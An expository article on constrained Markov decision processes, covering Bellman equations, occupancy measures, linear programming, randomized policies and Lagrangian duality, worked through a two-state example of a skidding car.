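# Constrained Markov decision processes and starting states from which the cost limit cannot be met

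## States, policies, rewards and costs

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, where the aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separate accumulated cost below a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, use it mainly to express safety requirements, such as that a delivery robot should be quick without running into people. The limit normally applies to the cost averaged over all possible starting states. There may be some starting states from which no behaviour can meet the limit, and designers then have to decide what the system should do there instead.

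A constrained Markov decision process extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. The simpler model has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1 at every step forever add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A designer can usually make this true by including more information in the state, such as a car's speed as well as its position.

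A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or random, with fixed probabilities for the actions in each state. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, so a car following one could brake at a junction today because of a near miss there yesterday.

The reward value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards:

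$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states that the process reaches after $s$.

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out two other common ways of adding up: the plain sum over a fixed number of steps, and the average reward per step over an endless run. For a stationary policy the discounted value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

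$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_r^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With finitely many states, this gives a system of linear equations, one per state, with exactly one solution.

### One reward, one best policy

A policy has a separate value for each starting state, so one policy may be better from the depot and another from the motorway. With a single reward, finitely many states and actions, and $\gamma$ below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state at once. No other policy, even a history-dependent one, achieves a higher value from any state. Szepesvári, in the lecture *2. The Fundamental Theorem*, calls this result "somewhat surprising". *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*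 (2014) credits Richard Bellman, in 1957, with showing that a deterministic optimum exists.

The proof runs through a second recursion. Write $V_r^*(s)$ for the highest value attainable from $s$. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V_r^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_r^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The right-hand side of the optimality equation maps one guess at the values to another. Applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Repeated application therefore brings every guess to the same limit, and the equation has only one solution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is zero everywhere, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state has a Bellman equation that coincides with the optimality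 equation, so its value must be $V_r^*(s)$ in every state.

A policy that uses memory cannot achieve a higher value than the best stationary policy from the same starting state. Szepesvári shows this by fixing a starting state and an arbitrary history-dependent policy, and computing the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. A stationary policy can reproduce these counts by choosing actions in each state in proportion to their counts there. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so the two policies have the same value from that starting state. The stationary policy depends on the starting state, and in general no single one matches the original policy from every start. With a single reward this is harmless, because the policy built from the optimality equation achieves the highest value from every state.

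Informally, the best action in a state depends on what can follow, not on how the process got there or how likely it was to get there. A better choice in one state can only improve the results from states that lead to it, so anyone solving the problem can ignore the starting distribution $\mu$, the probabilities with which the process begins in each state. This is also why it matters little that definitions of an optimal policy differ in the literature. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires the policy to be best from every starting state, whereas *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* requires it to be best only from the given initial state, so any policy that meets the first definition also meets the second.

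Even with one reward, the result does not always hold. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that when the system observes only part of the state, there is in general no stationary policy that is best from every state. When the process runs for a fixed number of steps, a deterministic optimal policy still exists, but it may have to depend on the time left. For example, a courier's best turn at a junction may depend on whether a minute or an hour remains.

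### A separate signal for cost

Suppose a robot has to move fast and avoid collisions. The obvious method is to subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward for speed, and working systems do this. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot with a single reward that rises when the robot walks at about 0.9 metres per second and falls when it hits walls, obstacles or pedestrians. Its designers chose the coefficients by trial and error in simulation.

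A fixed penalty can be too small to deter unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. OpenAI prefers to set an acceptable collision rate first and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

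Choosing a very large penalty is not a reliable solution. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a penalty of 100 per collision can fail if enough reward lies elsewhere, or if the learned estimates of value are wrong in unfamiliar situations. A penalty can also be too large. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), which concerns cars recovering from a skid, raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, probably because the car became too cautious in mid-skid. Halving the weight on progress also lowered it. Those tests varied one weight at a time around settings that worked, so they are evidence that results are sensitive to the weights, but not that good weights cannot be found.

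Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may prevent the system from learning anything. Builders of walking robots report the same difficulty. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) explains that reward coefficients express only the relative weight of each term, so finding a set that produces the desired gait takes repeated trials. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of deep learning in general. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs with different coefficients to produce a neural network with half its parameters set to zero.

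They also prove that sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the solution to the constrained problem. For example, suppose we want to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The solution is $x = \pi/6$. If we replace the limit with a penalty, we minimise $\cos x + k \sin x$. For every $k$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For every $k$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be. At $k = 1$ the two endpoints tie, so no value of $k$ gives $\pi/6$.

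Another argument for a stated limit is accountability. An outsider can check the limit, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but, as Ramirez and colleagues observe, can pass for routine tuning.

Penalties can still be useful. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot rewarded only for forward speed tilted by more than 30 degrees and broke its limits with an estimated probability of 0.85. A fixed penalty significantly reduced both the tilt and the probability. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and object to them only for requirements that are not negotiable.

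A more serious doubt is that constraints may only move the problem of telling a machine what people want, since somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like rewards, can come from human data. They also conjecture that a split into "do"s and "don't"s carries over better between tasks, because a rule against striking people is the same whatever the robot is assembling. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help a designer who has left out a hazard. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a long-standing view in the field, holds that a single reward can describe every goal. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that constrained problems contradict the narrow reading of this hypothesis, on which one reward function suffices for any problem.

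Each choice has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The cost value $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected sum of future costs, discounted in the same way as rewards. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so the theorem about a single reward also applies to cost alone. Some deterministic stationary policy therefore has the lowest cost value from every state at once. This is the minimum-cost policy, and its cost value from $s$ is $V_c^*(s)$.

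### A car on a clear road and in a skid

A two-state example shows how reward and cost can conflict. A car is either in state A, on a clear road, or in state B, skidding. Each run of the process, or episode, starts in B with probability $\beta$ and in A with probability $1-\beta$.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear road) | wait | 0 | 0 | the episode ends |
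| A (clear road) | go slow | 1 | 0 | the episode ends |
| A (clear road) | go fast | 3 | 1 | the episode ends |
| B (skidding) | brake | 0 | 2 | the car is in A |
| B (skidding) | carry on | 4 | 5 | the episode ends |

There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the shrinking argument behind the theorem does not apply. But every episode ends after at most two actions, so we can compute the values backwards, first for A and then for B. The time left does not matter, because a car in A has the same three options whether it started there or reached it by braking.

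If only reward counts, the best action from A is to go fast, so $V_r^*(A) = 3$. From B, braking earns 0 and then 3 from A, while carrying on earns 4, so $V_r^*(B) = 4$. The best policy is to go fast in A and carry on in B, whatever $\beta$ is. This policy costs 1 from A and 5 from B.

Now cost alone. In A the car can wait or go slow at no cost, so $V_c^*(A) = 0$. In B it pays 2 for braking and nothing afterwards, or 5 for carrying on:

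$$V_c^*(B) = \min\{2 + 0,\; 5\} = 2.$$

A minimum-cost policy brakes in B and never goes fast in A. Waiting and going slow have the same cost, but going slow earns a reward of 1, so there is no reason to wait.

Charging a fixed fine per unit of cost combines reward and cost into one signal, and the theorem then guarantees a single policy that is best from both states. If the fine is below 1/2, the car still carries on in B and goes fast in A. Between 1/2 and 2, it brakes in B and then goes fast. Above 2, it brakes and then goes slow. As the fine rises, the expected cost from B drops from 5 to 3 to 2, and the expected cost from A drops from 1 to 0. Values in between are possible only when the fine is exactly 1/2 or 2, where policies tie. A designer who wanted an expected cost of 4 from B would need a fine of exactly 1/2, and one who wanted 1/2 from A would need a fine of exactly 2.

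No fine, however high, brings the cost from B below 2. The car is already skidding there, and no available action has a lower cost than braking. Suppose the designer limits the car's expected total cost to 1. From A, the car can go fast, earn 3 and meet the limit exactly. From B, every policy exceeds the limit, which leaves open what the car should do there.

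## Altman's constrained Markov decision process

The standard form of the constrained problem does not address this question, because it applies the limit only to an average over starting states. If the car starts in the skid one time in four ($\beta = 0.25$), low-cost episodes from A can offset high-cost ones from B. Many policies then keep the overall average cost at or below 1, although none of them keeps the average cost from B alone within that limit.

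Write $V_r^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_r^{\pi}(s)$ for the reward value averaged over the starting distribution, and $V_c^{\pi}(\mu)$ for the cost value averaged in the same way. The designer sets a cost limit $d$ and looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) \le d.$$

The maximum is over all policies, including randomized and history-dependent ones. If there are $K$ kinds of cost, say collisions and energy use, each has its own cost function $c_k$ and limit $d_k$, and the policy must meet all the limits. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the example of a factory owner who decides at regular intervals whether to repair a machine. The owner wants to minimize the working cost while keeping the opportunity cost under a limit.

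This kind of limit constrains the average cost over starting states and all later randomness, so a single episode's cost may be far more than $d$.

### Origins in operations research

The early theory mostly concerned the long-run average cost per step, without discounting. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising average cost under linear conditions on how often the process visits each state and takes each action. Earlier solutions worked only if, under every deterministic stationary policy, there was at most one group of states that the process could settle into and keep revisiting. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, credit Derman, and later Hordijk and Kallenberg, with solving the constrained problem for finitely many states and actions by linear programming.

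Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, instead subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward. They were interested in computers and communication networks, which handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters. They assumed that, under every deterministic stationary policy, the process can reach one particular state from every other state. A stationary policy then has the same long-run average reward and cost wherever the process starts, because the first few steps don't affect the long-run average. A cost limit could therefore be met either from every starting state or from none. With discounting, the first steps count most, so the starting state matters.

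The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For finitely many states, Altman determines which visiting frequencies and combinations of costs are achievable, identifies simple classes of policies that contain an optimal one, and reduces the problem to a linear programme. He also uses Lagrange multipliers on the costs to derive a dual linear programme, and extends the results to infinitely many states and actions. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a unified approach to problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Later work on the discounted problem usually starts from two of the book's theorems, one on stationary policies and the other on the linear programme.

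### Counting visits

The counts of how often a policy takes each action in each state, which served above for a single reward, also make the constrained problem tractable. For a process that starts according to $\mu$ and follows $\pi$, define

$$x^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

This is the policy's occupancy measure, which has one number for each state-action pair. The numbers add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Many authors multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1, like probabilities.

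The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $\Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding up over time gives

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both values are therefore linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities, because changing those probabilities in one state can change how often the process visits other states.

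The occupancy numbers cannot take arbitrary values, because the process has to get to a state before it can act there. Let $x(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. The process can be in $s$ because it started there, or because it was in some state $s'$ one step earlier and moved to $s$. Splitting the sum over time into $t=0$ and everything later gives one equation for each state:

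$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

These are the flow equations. The left side counts visits to $s$ and the right side counts arrivals, with a factor $\gamma$ for the extra step.

The flow equations lead to a proof that stationary policies suffice, however many costs there are. Take any policy $\pi$, with or without memory, and let $x$ be its occupancy measure. Define a stationary policy by

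$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{x(s)}$$

wherever $x(s) > 0$, with any choice of action elsewhere. Under $\pi'$ the process moves from $s'$ to $s$ with probability $P^{\pi'}(s|s') = \sum_a \pi'(a|s')P(s|s',a)$. Since $x(s',a) = x(s')\pi'(a|s')$, the flow equations for $\pi$ become

$$x(s) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} x(s')\,P^{\pi'}(s|s').$$

The visit counts of $\pi'$ satisfy the same equations. Let $D$ be the sum over all states of the absolute differences between any two solutions. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes $\mu$. The probabilities of moving out of each state add up to 1, so the remaining equations imply $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D = 0$. The two policies therefore match in how often they visit each state and take each action, and they have the same average reward and the same average of every cost.

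The car's episodes have no discounting, but they end after at most two actions, so the counts are finite and the construction still works. Under one policy with memory, the car brakes in B, always goes slow after a skid, and goes fast with probability 2/3 if it starts on a clear road. It goes fast in $0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.5$ of all episodes and passes through A exactly once per episode, so the matching stationary policy brakes in B and goes fast in A with probability 1/2. Both policies earn 2 and cost 1 on average, but their costs from each starting state differ. The policy with memory costs 2/3 from A and 2 from B, while the stationary one costs 1/2 from A and 2.5 from B.

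This assumes that the reward and all the costs share one discount factor, because the occupancy measure depends on $\gamma$ and a stationary policy that reproduces it for one value of $\gamma$ may not do so for another. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Varagapriya studies policies that must respect the limits under the worst case among many possible transition probabilities, and points to an example in which a policy that changes over time does better than every stationary one.

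### The linear programme

The uniqueness argument also works in reverse. Any non-negative numbers $x(s,a)$ that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, namely the one obtained by dividing $x(s,a)$ by $x(s)$. So instead of searching over policies, a designer can search over these numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d, \\
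& \sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \;\text{ for every } s, \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear programme: the objective and the conditions are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. There is one unknown for each pair of state and action, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost. Once a solver has found the best $x$, dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy.

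The division is undefined in states with $x(s) = 0$, which the system never visits under the optimal policy. Varagapriya allows any action in these states, which doesn't affect the average. But the solution then doesn't specify which action to take if the system does reach such a state, for example because the model's transition probabilities were slightly wrong.

The optimality equation is not enough here because a limit on total cost links the states. Any cost the car incurs in the skid leaves less of that limit for the clear road. The linear programme handles all the states together.

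For the car there are five unknowns. Let $f$ be the expected number of times per episode that it goes fast and $b$ the expected number of times that it carries on through a skid. As before, it has no reason to wait. The car starts in B a quarter of the time, so it brakes $0.25 - b$ times per episode. It is in A whenever it starts there or has just braked, which makes $0.75 + (0.25 - b) = 1 - b$ times, and it goes slow on $1 - b - f$ of them. The average cost and reward are

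$$\text{cost} = f + 2(0.25 - b) + 5b = 0.5 + f + 3b,$$

$$\text{reward} = (1 - b - f) + 3f + 4b = 1 + 2f + 3b.$$

Even a policy that always brakes and then goes slow costs 0.5 on average, so the limit allows another 0.5. Going fast earns 2 extra units of reward per unit of cost, while carrying on earns only 1. The car should therefore use all of the remaining 0.5 for going fast, so $f = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. It then passes through A once in every episode, so the optimal policy brakes in B, goes fast in A with probability 0.5, and earns 2. Its cost is 0.5 from A and 2.5 from B, and the average is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 2.5 = 1$, which is the limit.

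### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Leaving out waiting, the car has four deterministic stationary policies.

| In B (skidding) | In A (clear road) | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | go slow | 0.5 | 1 |
| carry on | go slow | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| brake | go fast | 1.5 | 3 |
| carry on | go fast | 2 | 3.25 |

Always going slow stays below the limit of 1, but it earns half as much as the optimal random policy. Always going fast exceeds the limit. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which ruling out random policies can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

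If the linear programme has a solution, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states, where $K$ is the number of cost limits. This is because a linear programme with a solution has one at a corner of the region that its conditions define. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of conditions other than $x(s,a) \ge 0$, and here there are as many of those conditions as states, plus $K$. Every state that the process visits needs at least one positive unknown, for the action taken there, so at most $K$ are left for additional actions. States that the process never visits can be left out of both counts. With one cost limit, the policy randomises in at most one state, which for the car is A.

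The same bound holds for long-run averages. Beutler and Ross first proved that an optimal policy need only mix two deterministic ones, and stated in a note added in proof that they need to be mixed in only one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* contains the bound of $K$ states under $K$ constraints, for processes that have a single group of recurring states under every deterministic policy.

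The timing of the coin toss can affect the average cost and reward. If the car picks one of two deterministic policies at the start of an episode and keeps to it, its average cost and reward are the averages of the two policies' figures. Tossing again at every step usually gives different results, and Beutler and Ross warn against confusing the two methods. With a fair coin and the first and last policies in the table, one toss per episode gives an average cost of 1.25, while a toss at every step gives 1.3125 because the car also combines braking with going fast, and carrying on with going slow. This difference doesn't arise for the optimal policy, since the two policies it mixes both brake in B and differ only in A.

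A random policy can be hard to defend in practice. A passenger might ask why the car went fast today and slow yesterday on the same clear road. Szepesvári makes the same point about a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, and adds that controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choices reproducible but no easier to explain.

But insisting on a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic stationary policy meets a given set of limits, so no efficient general method is known. His proof, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains it, turns the question into a puzzle about round trips. The states are $N$ cities, the actions are the roads out of each city, and every departure from the home city costs 1. A deterministic stationary policy takes the same road out of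 a city every time. If it brings the traveller home after $m$ steps, it does so again every $m$ steps, for a total discounted cost of

$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

The traveller cannot visit any city twice before returning home, because the policy would take the same road out again and loop forever. Two limits, one on the cost and one on its negative, can together require the cost to be exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy meets both only if $m = N$, so the route must visit every city exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. If random policies are allowed, a linear programme can again decide whether the limits can be met.

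### Putting a price on cost

The other way to solve the constrained problem is to replace the limit with a price. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian of a policy is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\mu) - \lambda\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ works like the fixed fine per unit of cost, except that $L$ also adds back $\lambda d$ for the cost that the limit allows. Since $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, maximising $L$ for a given $\lambda$ is an ordinary Markov decision problem with the single reward $r - \lambda c$, and some deterministic stationary policy solves it.

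Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ over all policies at price $\lambda$, and let $R^*$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit. A policy that meets the limit has $V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - d \le 0$, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. Hence $g(\lambda) \ge R^*$ at every price, and each price gives an upper bound on what is achievable. The dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound. For the car with $d = 1$,

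$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 3.25 - \lambda & \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le \tfrac12, \\ 3 - \tfrac12\lambda & \text{for } \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 2, \\ 1 + \tfrac12\lambda & \text{for } \lambda \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

The bound $g$ reaches its minimum of 2 at $\lambda = 2$. The optimal policy's reward is also 2, so the bound is tight. This equality between the lowest bound and the best achievable reward is called strong duality.

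With finitely many states and actions, strong duality holds whenever some policy meets the limit, because it holds for every linear programme that has a solution. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extends it to infinitely many states that can be listed one by one, under certain conditions. The dual is also a linear programme, with one unknown $v(s)$ for each state and one for the price:

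$$\min_{v,\;\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) + \lambda d \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state and action. For a given price, the smallest possible $v(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and the inequalities are the optimality equation with the maximum written out action by action. At a price of 2 the car has $v(A) = 1$ and $v(B) = -3$, and the dual objective is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-3) + 2 \times 1 = 2$.

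The right fine exists because the car can randomise. By mixing deterministic policies, it can reach every combination of cost and reward that lies between theirs. On a graph of reward against cost, the best attainable combinations lie on straight lines from the first policy in the table, at (0.5, 1), to the third, at (1.5, 3), and then to the fourth, at (2, 3.25). The slopes of these lines are 2 and 1/2, which are also the fixed fines at which the car changed its behaviour. The optimum at cost 1 is halfway along the first line. The earlier problem of minimising $\cos x$ with $\sin x \le 0.5$ didn't allow mixing, so its solution lay on a curve that no fine could reach. Choosing $x = 0$ or $x = \pi/2$ with equal probability would have met the limit on average and given an expected cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the best single $x$.

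The multiplier also measures how much more the car could earn per unit increase in the limit. Raising $d$ from 1 to 1.1 would let the car go fast more often and earn 2.2 instead of 2, a gain of 2 per unit of extra cost. That rate holds while the limit is between 0.5 and 1.5.

### Slater's condition

Many results about constrained processes assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly under the limit. The car satisfies it, since braking and then going slow costs only 0.5. Strong duality does not depend on the condition when there are finitely many states and actions, but the condition does keep the multiplier from being arbitrarily large. Let $\pi_0$ be a policy strictly under the limit and $\lambda^*$ a price with the lowest bound. Then

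$$R^* = g(\lambda^*) \ge V_r^{\pi_0}(\mu) + \lambda^*\big(d - V_c^{\pi_0}(\mu)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{R^* - V_r^{\pi_0}(\mu)}{d - V_c^{\pi_0}(\mu)}.$$

For the car this gives $\lambda^* \le (2-1)/(1-0.5) = 2$, which happens to be the exact value. The bound weakens as the slack under the limit shrinks. With $d = 0.5$ there is no slack, so the car must brake and never go fast. Every $\lambda \ge 2$ then minimizes $g(\lambda)$, so there is no largest optimal multiplier. If the limit were lower still, no policy would meet it, and $g(\lambda)$ would decrease without bound as $\lambda$ increased.

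With infinitely many actions, a problem without slack may have no finite multiplier. Suppose a driver chooses a speed $a$ between 0 and 1 once, for a reward of $\sqrt{a}$ and a cost of $a$, with a cost limit of 0. Only $a = 0$ meets the limit. But for any multiplier $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the speed that maximizes $\sqrt{a} - \lambda a$ is $1/(4\lambda^2)$, which is always above 0, because the ratio of reward to cost grows without bound as $a$ approaches 0. Beutler and Ross allow infinitely many actions and prove that a finite multiplier exists if some policy is strictly under the limit. They also report that no finite multiplier works in some problems whose limit equals the lowest attainable cost. It was unclear to them how to find the best policy in those problems.

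### The right price and the wrong policy

At a price of 2 per unit of cost, the car's choices are worth the following:

- In A, waiting is worth 0, going slow is worth 1, and going fast is worth $3 - 2 \times 1 = 1$.
- In B, braking is worth $0 - 2 \times 2 + 1 = -3$, including the value of then being in A, and carrying on is worth $4 - 2 \times 5 = -6$.

Going slow and going fast give the same Lagrangian, so every policy that brakes in B and never waits in A has a Lagrangian of $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-3) + 2 \times 1 = 2$, however often it goes fast. The cost of such a policy can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

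A designer who computes the correct multiplier and then solves the ordinary problem with reward $r - 2c$ may therefore get the wrong policy. Standard methods return a deterministic policy, which either always goes fast and breaks the limit, or always goes slow and earns only 1. Adjusting the multiplier does not help, because the car switches from one policy to the other at 2. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that the best multiplier reduces the problem to a single reward the "scalarization fallacy". The optimal policy maximises this single reward, but whenever it has to randomise, infinitely many other policies maximise it too.

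He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. But if a player always plays rock, the opponent has a reason to switch to paper. The opponent can gain nothing by switching only if the player also mixes the three options evenly. In the constrained problem, the price is the opponent's strategy. It should rise if the car always goes fast, because the car's cost then exceeds the limit, and fall if the car always goes slow. The price stays at 2 only if the car's average cost is exactly 1.

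This gives the missing condition. Beutler and Ross prove that a policy is optimal if, at some price $\lambda \ge 0$, it maximises the priced reward and its cost is exactly $d$. Their theorem concerns long-run averages, but the argument carries over. Let $\hat\pi$ be such a policy and $\pi$ any other policy that meets the limit. Then

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu) \;\le\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu) + \lambda\big(d - V_c^{\pi}(\mu)\big) \;\le\; V_r^{\hat\pi}(\mu) + \lambda\big(d - V_c^{\hat\pi}(\mu)\big) \;=\; V_r^{\hat\pi}(\mu).$$

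The first step holds because $\pi$ meets the limit, the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the priced reward, and the last because the cost of $\hat\pi$ is exactly $d$. If the car brakes in B and goes fast in A with probability $p$, its average cost is $0.5 + p$, which equals 1 only when $p = 0.5$. No policy that meets the limit, even one with memory, can earn more than 2.

The proof of Beutler and Ross also suggests a practical method. As the price rises, the cost of the policies that maximise the priced reward never increases. A designer can solve the ordinary problem at different prices to find where the cost jumps from above the limit to below it, then mix the two policies on either side of the jump in the proportion that makes the cost exactly $d$. For the car, the jump is at a price of 2 for every $\beta$, because the tie in A does not involve the starting distribution. The proportion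 depends on $\beta$ because it is calculated from the average cost.

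## Why the best policy depends on where the process starts

With a single reward, the best action on a clear road is the same however often episodes start in a skid. A limit on average cost removes this independence. If the car brakes in B and goes fast in A with probability $p$, its average cost is $p + 2\beta$, because every episode passes through A once and a share $\beta$ of episodes also pays 2 for braking. With $d = 1$ and $\beta$ up to 0.5, the optimal policy uses the whole limit:

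$$p = 1 - 2\beta, \qquad \text{reward} = 1 + 2p = 3 - 4\beta.$$

A car that never starts in a skid should always go fast on a clear road. If it starts in a skid a quarter of the time, it should go fast on half of its passes through A, and if it starts there half the time, it should never go fast. If it starts there more than half the time, no policy meets the limit. For each $\beta$ above 0 and up to 0.5, there is only one optimal stationary policy, because an optimal policy must maximise the priced reward at a price of 2 and cost exactly 1. No stationary policy is optimal for two values of $\beta$ in this range.

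If a designer computes the policy for $\beta = 0.25$ and the winter is worse than expected, with $\beta = 0.4$, the car still goes fast half the time and its average cost is 1.3. In a mild winter with $\beta = 0.1$, the cost is only 0.7, but the car earns 2 when it could earn 2.6.

The best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is, even when what happens after one start cannot affect the other. In the two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a process in the left state can stay there, which adds nothing to the reward or to a second total, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward and $-1$ to the second total. A step in the right state adds 1 to both. The second total must average at least 0 across starts, so gains from starts on the right can offset losses from starts on the left. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts. If the process starts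 on the left with probability $\beta$ above 1/2, the best policy is to stay there with probability $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$, which is 1/2 for $\beta = 2/3$ and 8/9 for $\beta = 0.9$.

### Replanning on the way

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the process has reached, so values can be computed backwards from the end of an episode. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique.

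*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example, which concerns long-run averages. From the starting state, the process moves with probability 1/2 into a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the controller makes the only decision. Action $a$ leads to a group of states that pays 10 dollars per step and has few bad states. Action $b$ leads to a group that pays 20 dollars per step, with 0.1 of the time spent in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. Under action $b$ it would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, so the controller has to choose $a$. If the process had started at $y$, action $b$ would meet the limit and earn twice as much as $a$.

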